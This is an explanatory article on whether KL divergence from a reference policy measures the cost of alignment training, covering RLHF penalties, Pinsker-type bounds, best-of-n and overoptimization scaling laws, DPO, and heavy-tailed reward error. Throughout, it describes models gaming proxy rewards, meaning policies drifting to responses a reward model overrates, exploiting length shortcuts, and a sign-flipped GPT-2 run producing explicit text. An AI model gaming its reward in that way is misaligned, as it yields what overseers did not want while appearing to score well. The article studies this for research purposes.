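# Is KL divergence from the reference policy a valid measure of alignment cost?

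## What KL divergence measures and what it is taken to stand for

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of large language models use it to track how far a model moves from its starting point as they train it to behave as people want. Many also penalise or cap this movement, on the assumption that a model that stays close to its starting point will keep most of its capabilities. This raises the question of whether a small KL divergence means that the model has lost little capability.

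The training in question comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate given responses; preference fine-tuning, where it learns to produce what people prefer; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where it is rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem. The main method of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to write responses that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people wanted, but may not match it. Lambert reports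 that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations penalize KL divergence to guard against this mismatch.

### Policies and the two directions of KL

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This distribution, written π(y | x), is the model's policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model from which developers measure, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Dividing one probability by the other gives the density ratio, π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of that response. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

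KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A response that has become about 2.7 (e) times as likely has a log-ratio of 1 nat, and one about 22,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of 10. The average log-ratio is never negative, has no upper limit, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Developers average again over prompts to get a value for a whole dataset.

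The formula above averages over the trained model's responses. This is the reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, and it is large when the trained model often writes things the reference would rarely have written. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the trained model has become unlikely to write things the reference wrote often. Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and after training the model gives each answer half the time. The reverse KL is then 1.61 nats and the forward KL is 0.64 nats. Because the order matters, KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance".

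Reverse KL is popular partly because it is easy to estimate. A developer samples responses from the model in training, looks up the probabilities that this model and the reference model gave to those responses, and averages the difference between the logarithms. Several estimators of this average exist, and some behave differently from others in training.

### From tokens to whole responses

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the KL of a response is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over the texts that the trained model writes. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Small values per token can therefore add up to a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a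 KL of 10 nats.

A small KL per token can add up to a large KL over a long answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a model with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Over eight training runs, the average KL on an extraction task rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then levelled off, even as the model kept widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. The paper calls this mild drift. If the KL per token were the same on answers the model generated itself, the total would be about 8 nats for a 100-token answer and about 82 for a 1,000-token one.

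The same paper warns that drift on other tasks may be larger, since it measured KL only on the correct completions for the extraction task. A KL value always depends on the set of prompts used to measure it. An average of 0.1 nats could mean no change on 99 prompts in 100 and a change of 10 nats on the remaining one. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measures behavioural drift as the KL between reasoning models and the models they came from. It computes this separately for prompts on machine ethics, toxicity and unfamiliar inputs, and splits the ethics prompts into ordinary ones and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

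### The penalised objective

Developers control KL in one of two ways. They can set a KL budget, a cap that the policy may not exceed, or they can subtract a KL penalty from the reward. With a penalty, training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where r is the reward, the average E runs over the model's own responses, and the coefficient β fixes how much reward each nat must earn to be worth paying for. This objective has an exact solution:

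π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert sets out the derivation in full. Rearranging the formula for π_opt gives r = β (log π_opt − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt.

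The best policy under the penalty keeps the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that rises exponentially with reward. If β is 0.1 and one response scores one point higher than another, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e to the power of 10, or about 22,000. A smaller β makes the reweighting steeper. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) observes that the penalised solution reweights what the base model already supports. In practice, a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so this limit excludes few responses.

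Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on a handful if several tie. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would give one answer every time, so the spread of its answers could not show how uncertain it is. Korbak et al. propose treating the reference policy as a Bayesian prior and exp(r/β) as evidence, which makes π_opt the posterior.

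If the penalty is part of the definition of the model that developers want, as this proposal holds, then a run may end 20 nats from the reference simply because the evidence was strong, and there is no reason to count the 20 nats as a loss. Most practitioners still speak of KL as something that training spends, and understanding that usage requires looking at what they introduced the penalty to protect.

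### Where the penalty came from

The penalty used in fine-tuning sequence models came from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to small recurrent networks that generated melodies and descriptions of molecules. A network trained on existing tunes generated melodies that wandered, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They did not believe that those rules captured what makes a melody good, and they wrote that hand-crafted rewards often cannot be fully trusted. They therefore penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the original network, which retained what it had learned from data. The penalty also favoured variety in the output.

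Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a large language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using rewards learned from human comparisons. The KL term served three purposes. It kept the model's output varied. It kept the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's scores were valid, since the reward model had been trained on samples from the original language model. In the tasks where the model continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, it was also part of the task definition, because the raters judged style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks that the reward model scored highly.

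They set fairly high KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive style and 10 for positive sentiment. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, so these targets work out to 0.25 and about 0.42 nats per token. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. β is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved, and two papers that report the same β may have trained very different policies.

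An accident in the same project shows that a model's output can stay close to the reference policy and still be bad. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model near natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write only that, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output".

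### What alignment costs

Alignment cost, which researchers often call the alignment tax, is what a model loses through alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general set of evaluations before safety training minus its score on the same set afterwards. The definition contains no KL term. Researchers choose which evaluations to include. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects earlier findings of weaker reasoning, worse calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) and less diverse output. A full account of the cost would cover knowledge and skills, calibration, diversity, and safe behaviour that the reference model already had.

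A cost defined in this way can be negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which discussed both alignment "taxes" and "bonuses", tested models on two sets of Python programming problems with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. With the prompt, smaller models did significantly worse, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. KL divergence cannot distinguish a loss in performance from a gain, because it is positive whenever the distribution changes.

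Suppose that the reference gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, and that training swaps these proportions. The reverse KL is 1.76 nats. If training had instead taken the model from 90% right to 90% wrong, the reverse KL would be the same. Nothing in the definition of KL connects it with loss. Any link between them comes from how training usually changes a model, and only experiments can establish it.

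### Three tests of the measure

People use KL divergence as a measure of alignment cost for different purposes, and evidence that supports one use may be irrelevant to another.

The most modest use is to **rank runs of one method**. A developer trains with a single recipe, varying β or the stopping point, and expects the runs with more KL to show more damage. Early results support this. Ziegler and colleagues found that letting the policy move further from the reference raised reward but made the text less natural. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that a larger penalty partly reduced forgetting. Even a correct ranking would not show much, though, because if every run drifts along much the same path, KL and damage both grow with training, and the number of training steps might rank the runs just as well.

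Researchers also use KL to compare different methods, which requires the stronger assumption that a nat of KL means the same thing whichever method produced it. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) plotted reward against KL for several training methods and reported as a weakness of DPO that it needed 25% more KL than the paper's own method to reach the same reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the highest reward attainable at each level of KL, using about a thousand samples per prompt from the base model. Any method can be compared against the resulting curve.

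*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* gives the practice some support. It found that win rates based on the proxy reward matched GPT-4's judgments only after a correction for KL, so KL carried some information about quality that the reward model had missed. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, however, found that averaging model weights gave a much better trade-off between alignment and forgetting than any KL penalty it tried. This does not settle the matter, since averaging might have done better because it kept KL smaller or because of something KL does not measure.

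Finally, a developer or a regulator might want a small KL to **guarantee a small cost**. This requires more than correlation, because no policy within the KL budget can be one that does serious harm, or at least none that training could plausibly reach. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. It constructs cases with three possible responses in which the reference policy gives very little probability to the one people like best on average. The KL constraint then forces a choice between the other two. RLHF puts nearly all its probability on the one with the higher fitted reward. The same KL limit also allows a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the other and achieves exponentially more utility.

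### What a given amount of KL guarantees

KL does guarantee something, and mathematicians have worked out exactly how much. Take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not, such as containing an insult. Let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained one. Sorting all responses into these two groups throws information away, and throwing information away can never increase KL (the data processing inequality). The KL between the two-outcome distributions, written kl(p || q), is therefore at most the KL between the full policies:

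p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π || π_ref)

The best-known consequence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of any event:

|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

Canonne (2022) gives a short proof of Pinsker's inequality in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*. The two-outcome KL equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)², which rearranges to the inequality. The bound is nearly exact for behaviours that are neither rare nor common. For example, moving a behaviour from 50% to 60% takes 0.020 nats, and the maximum change under the inequality for that KL is 10.0 percentage points.

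Pinsker's inequality has two weaknesses. First, the change it permits reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so it gives no information at or above that KL. Canonne recommends a bound due to Bretagnolle and Huber, √(1 − exp(−KL)), which always stays below 1. At 10 nats, however, it permits a change of 99.998 points, which offers no practical protection. Second, Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare behaviours, because its proof replaces x(1 − x) with 1/4, and x(1 − x) is far smaller than that when x is tiny. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, shows that two-outcome distributions are enough to find the tightest general bound, and that Pinsker's inequality approaches it only near zero KL.

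When a behaviour's reference probability is known, solving the two-outcome formula for p directly is better than using Pinsker's inequality. The solution has no closed form, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it can be computed numerically and is always at least as tight as the simplified bounds. The table gives the solutions for a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses.

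| Reverse KL of the response (nats) | Largest change under Pinsker's inequality (percentage points) | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100 (no limit) | 18% |
| 10 | no limit | 76% |

The direct calculation gives a much stricter limit than Pinsker's inequality, and it is reassuring in one sense: a divergence of 0.1 nats cannot make a one-in-a-million behaviour common. But it can make the behaviour appear in about 12,000 of every million responses. At 10 nats, which a 1,000-token response reaches at only 0.01 nats per token, the behaviour can appear in about three out of four responses. Policies can reach these limits. For example, a policy that makes every response with the behaviour about 12,000 times as likely, and every other response about 1.2% less likely, has a divergence of exactly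 0.1 nats. The calculation does not show whether training ever produces such a policy.

A harmless change can produce a much larger KL divergence. Suppose the reference model opens one response in 1,000 with a certain polite phrase, and the trained model opens every response with it but otherwise continues as the reference would after that opening. Each response the trained model writes is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, so the reverse KL is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the trained model never writes the responses that made up the other 99.9% of the reference's output. The reverse KL is nearly seventy times as large as that of raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to 1.2%, and would be enough to raise that behaviour to about 55%.

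## Reward-model overoptimization: true reward plotted against KL

Policies within the same KL budget can do serious harm or none. Finding out which kind training produces requires optimising a model against a proxy reward and measuring both its KL from the reference policy and its true reward along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this on a large scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and later work that plots reward against KL usually starts from their curves.

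*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses KL to measure the amount of optimization, which is not the same as its cost. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, published earlier that year, gives a simple case. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Suppose someone keeps drawing responses from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is then the negative logarithm of the set's probability. It is 2.3 nats if the set is the top 10% of responses, and 10 nats if it is the top 1 in 22,000. KL here measures how selective the search was, but whether the response is any good depends on how the set was chosen.

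### A reward model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgments to plot the whole curve would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model instead. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. Its "gold" score counted as the true reward by definition. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the one with the higher score as preferred. The team collected 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

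They then optimised the policy against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they left the policy unchanged, generated n responses from it and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In the reinforcement learning (RL) runs, they trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was free to drift from the reference policy.

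With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

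Results for single prompts are noisy like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which shows that it does not score riddles perfectly. Gao and colleagues measured how far a proxy departs from another model. They note that any mismatch between the labels and what people want would be a further source of overoptimization, which their set-up cannot capture.

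### The two fitted laws

The curves turned out to have simple shapes when drawn against d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the reference policy's average gold score set to zero, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n law is a parabola in d, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where KL is four times its value at the peak. Under the RL law the decline is slower, and the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 (e²) times the KL of the peak. The RL law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it for very small KL.

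The team chose the form of the best-of-n law using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL, and then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new data followed the law's prediction.

Noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward rises and then falls if the noise is independent of the gold reward and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a real gain in gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and the β term, to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the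 point where it helps.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives how errors in the proxy reward affect the policy. The optimal KL-penalised policy weights each response by an exponential factor. If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, this factor is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a response that the proxy overrates by half a point gets an undeserved factor of e⁵, or about 148. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference adds the logs of the two factors, so KL counts movement towards better responses and movement towards overrated ones in the same unit.

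KL is an awkward measure of alignment cost even within one method, because gold reward rises with KL up to a peak and then falls. Two policies with the same gold reward can therefore have very different KL. The position and height of the peak also depend on the proxy reward model. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised gold reward at any KL.

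Changing the policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With the method and the proxy fixed, KL was a good predictor of when gold reward would start to fall, at least for the two policy sizes tested.

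### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues did not have to estimate the KL of best-of-n from samples, because there is a formula for it. Rank all responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best draw is the derivative of this, n uⁿ⁻¹. Because a single draw has density 1, n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio, so best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely. KL is the average of its logarithm over the selected responses:

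KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n when u is the best of n draws. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats when n is large.

The formula doesn't depend on what the scores mean. Picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the policy by 5.9 nats whether the scores come from an excellent reward model or a scrambled checksum of the text. The responses picked by the reward model are much better than the average ones picked by the checksum.

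Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL, though several papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the preferred output approaches one, double its original value, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

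The derivation fails when the same response can appear more than once among the n draws. The rank u then contains more information than the response, so by the data processing inequality the formula gives an upper bound on the KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound with a similar argument and shows that it becomes an equality when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score.

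The error in the standard formula for best-of-n's KL depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. This is negligible for a long essay unless n is enormous, because any exact text is very unlikely. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found that the formula was a loose upper bound even at n of about 20. They propose an estimator based on the selected response's probability under the reference policy, which closely matched the true KL in their tests. If anything, published curves based on the standard formula therefore overstate best-of-n's KL and make it look less efficient than it is.

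### The square-root law

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. There is a general reason for this. Let μ be the average reward under the reference policy. For any policy π and any positive number t,

t (E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL(π || π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(t(r − μ))]

If the reward under the reference policy is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, or has tails at least as thin as that, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest bound leaves

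E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ √(2 KL)

Mroueh proved that this ceiling holds for language model alignment and stressed that no algorithm can exceed it, because it depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy. The table compares the ceiling with the reward best-of-n achieves when reward is exactly normally distributed.

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain of best-of-n (standard deviations) | Ceiling from the square-root law |
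|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling throughout. Its returns diminish quickly, with an increase from 16 samples to 60,000 multiplying the KL by more than five but the gain by only about 2.4.

The same argument, applied to the true reward with its sign reversed, shows that a policy's average true reward can fall at most σ√(2 KL) below the reference average. This guarantee is weak, since 0.1 nats allows a fall of 0.45 standard deviations and 10 nats allows 4.5. It also requires thin tails. When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, its score can rise enormously at almost no KL. Rewards with a fixed range avoid that problem, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the law for them. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, Pinsker's inequality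 limits the gain to R_max √(KL/2). Mroueh objects that most reward models have no fixed range because their final layer can output any number.

Even the best attainable gain depends on more than reverse KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the optimal penalised policy gains exactly the penalty coefficient times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. For normally distributed rewards of equal spread, the forward and reverse KL are equal and the square-root law holds exactly. For other rewards they can differ, so two tasks with the same reverse KL can have different maximum gains.

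### What a nat buys under different methods

Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach a given improvement and to reach the point where true reward began to fall. They attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n chooses only among samples from the reference policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each RL update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

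*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can add KL without changing its proxy or gold reward, as with the polite opening phrase described earlier, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, although RL started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher gold peak.

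*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a newer paper, supports the finding with a firmer baseline, the highest reward attainable at each KL. It compared best-of-n, PPO, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another RL algorithm, with this limit. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model, and responding safely to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n lay on or near the limit at every KL, although at the high end it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every KL tested, even after an extensive search for good settings, which means that much of their KL came from changes that did not raise the reward.

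This undermines reward-against-KL plots as a way to rank methods, unless the developer wants to keep KL itself small. It does not show whether the extra KL is harmful. The extra KL might come from harmless rewording, or from lost abilities that a reward for good summaries would not measure.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimization by training policies with several penalty coefficients. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, regardless of the coefficient. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL on the same curve, so a developer could have obtained the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at that KL. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, but with no measurable gain in gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

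According to the paper, the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version. This limit slowed the growth of KL from the reference and, for unknown reasons, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. An explicit penalty might help more with a training method that lacks this limit.

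The experiment supports using KL to rank runs of a single method. Runs with different penalties had different KL at the same training step, and the gold reward varied with KL, so KL carried information that a step count would have missed. The experiment also weakens the case for the penalty as protection, since the penalty did nothing that a stopping rule could not do.

Aminian and colleagues studied soft best-of-n, another way to restrain optimization. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the proxy score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. They found that this reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy was poor.

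### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and related methods never query a separate reward model, so it was not obvious that they could overoptimize one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty coefficients each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

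As KL grew, the win rate again rose and then fell. Runs with loose KL budgets often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model reached the highest KL and its win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these data support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact form.

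Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the training data equally well. DPO has an implicit reward, proportional to the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, and its loss depends only on differences in this reward within each pair. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to three possible responses, and the dataset contains one rater who prefers the first to the second and another who prefers the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two equal probability, whether it splits its output evenly between them or puts everything on the third response, which nobody rated. In a small artificial task, the team observed all three methods shift substantial probability to sequences absent from the preference data.

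KL tracked win rate better here than the other metrics a developer might watch. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had much relation to win rate. But a small KL budget did not stop models from exploiting shortcuts. At every model size, the length of a response predicted its log-ratio better under small KL budgets than under large ones. The team suggests that a model kept close to the reference policy relies more on simple features such as length.

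### How much KL the preference data can support

True reward rises and then falls as KL grows, and the curves of Gao and colleagues do not give a general rule for where a developer should stop. Training the proxy on more comparisons moved the results in the expected direction, but α and β followed no clean pattern as the amount of data changed. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain in true reward scales roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

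Their theory starts from a simplified world. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. Someone compares M pairs without knowing which prompt will come up. Whatever policy a developer then builds from the comparisons, its average gain obeys

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

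In the proof, the limit in K is the square-root law again. The limit in M follows from how many responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside the data brings no gain on average. The best possible outcome is therefore to find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The bound holds for both noisy and perfect labels.

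A developer can come close to this limit. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, they give a full ranking of that set, and the policy can pick the best relevant response from a random sample as large as the budget allows. For large K and M, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

The experiment used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses to up to 1,000 prompts. The experiment then measured the highest gold reward each proxy reached under best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt and n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL. It also reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy score, which imitates an ideal run of RL with a KL penalty.

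The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise flipped about a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, while growth in proportion to log M came much closer. With clean labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, against 99.2% for √log M, but statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. Over this range √log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, which makes it hard to tell one gently curving function from another.

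The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), where M is the number of preference comparisons and p is how widely a comparison applies across prompts. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as much preference data would raise the budget by only about 2.3 nats. The budget's absolute size is harder to set than its growth, because nobody knows the value of p for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 10.3 nats if p is 0.1 and 5.7 if p is 0.001.

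The theory accounts better for gains leveling off than for gains reversing. Within the model, a proxy that makes the best use of the comparisons has an average error of zero under any policy built from them, so a larger budget never lowers the expected true reward. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues saw requires a proxy worse than the data allow. The experiments tested how the peak reward grows with M, but did not test the budget rule.

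They also involved no policy training. Best-of-n and the reweighting both achieve close to the maximum reward possible at a given KL, whereas PPO has needed many more nats for the same gain. A developer who applied a KL limit from this rule to a PPO run might well stop before the policy had learned much of what it could from the comparisons.

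## Heavy-tailed reward error: large proxy gains at almost no KL

The square-root law limits how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL, but it assumes that extreme rewards are very rare under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what can happen when they are not rare enough. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. If the error has a heavy tail, they prove, there are policies with an enormous average proxy reward, a KL divergence close to zero and no more true utility than the reference policy.

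### Heavy and light tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail, the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a large value x, falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(ax) P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive a. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a normal or exponential distribution, the tail falls at least as fast as some exponential.

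The difference becomes very large at high values. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, an error above 20 is about 22,000 times rarer than one above 10, and an error above 40 is about 485 million times rarer than one above 20. If the error instead follows the power law P(X > x) = x⁻³, doubling the threshold makes an error above it only eight times rarer, no matter how high the threshold already is.

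### How a tiny KL buys a large reward

The proof constructs a policy from the reference policy, whose reward distribution is heavy-tailed and shifted to have mean zero. For a constant c and a high threshold t, the new policy gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t and scales down the probability of all other rewards so that the total remains one. Relative probabilities within each of the two groups stay the same.

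Every reward in the upper group is larger than t, and the group now has probability c/t, so it adds at least c to the mean. The rest of the distribution hardly changes. A larger t makes the high rewards rarer but also bigger, and the two effects cancel.

The KL divergence has one term for each group:

KL = (c/t) log[(c/t) / P(X > t)] + (1 − c/t) log[(1 − c/t) / P(X ≤ t)]

The second term goes to zero as t grows, because both probabilities in it approach one. The first is at most (c/t) log[1/P(X > t)]. With a heavy tail, log[1/P(X > t)] grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this bound also goes to zero. The KL therefore goes to zero while the mean stays at least c higher than before, for any choice of c.

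The table shows this for the power law x⁻³, starting at x = 1, with c = 10. Rewards above t average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15, more than the guaranteed 10.

| Threshold t | Rate of rewards above t, reference policy | Rate, new policy | Rise in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
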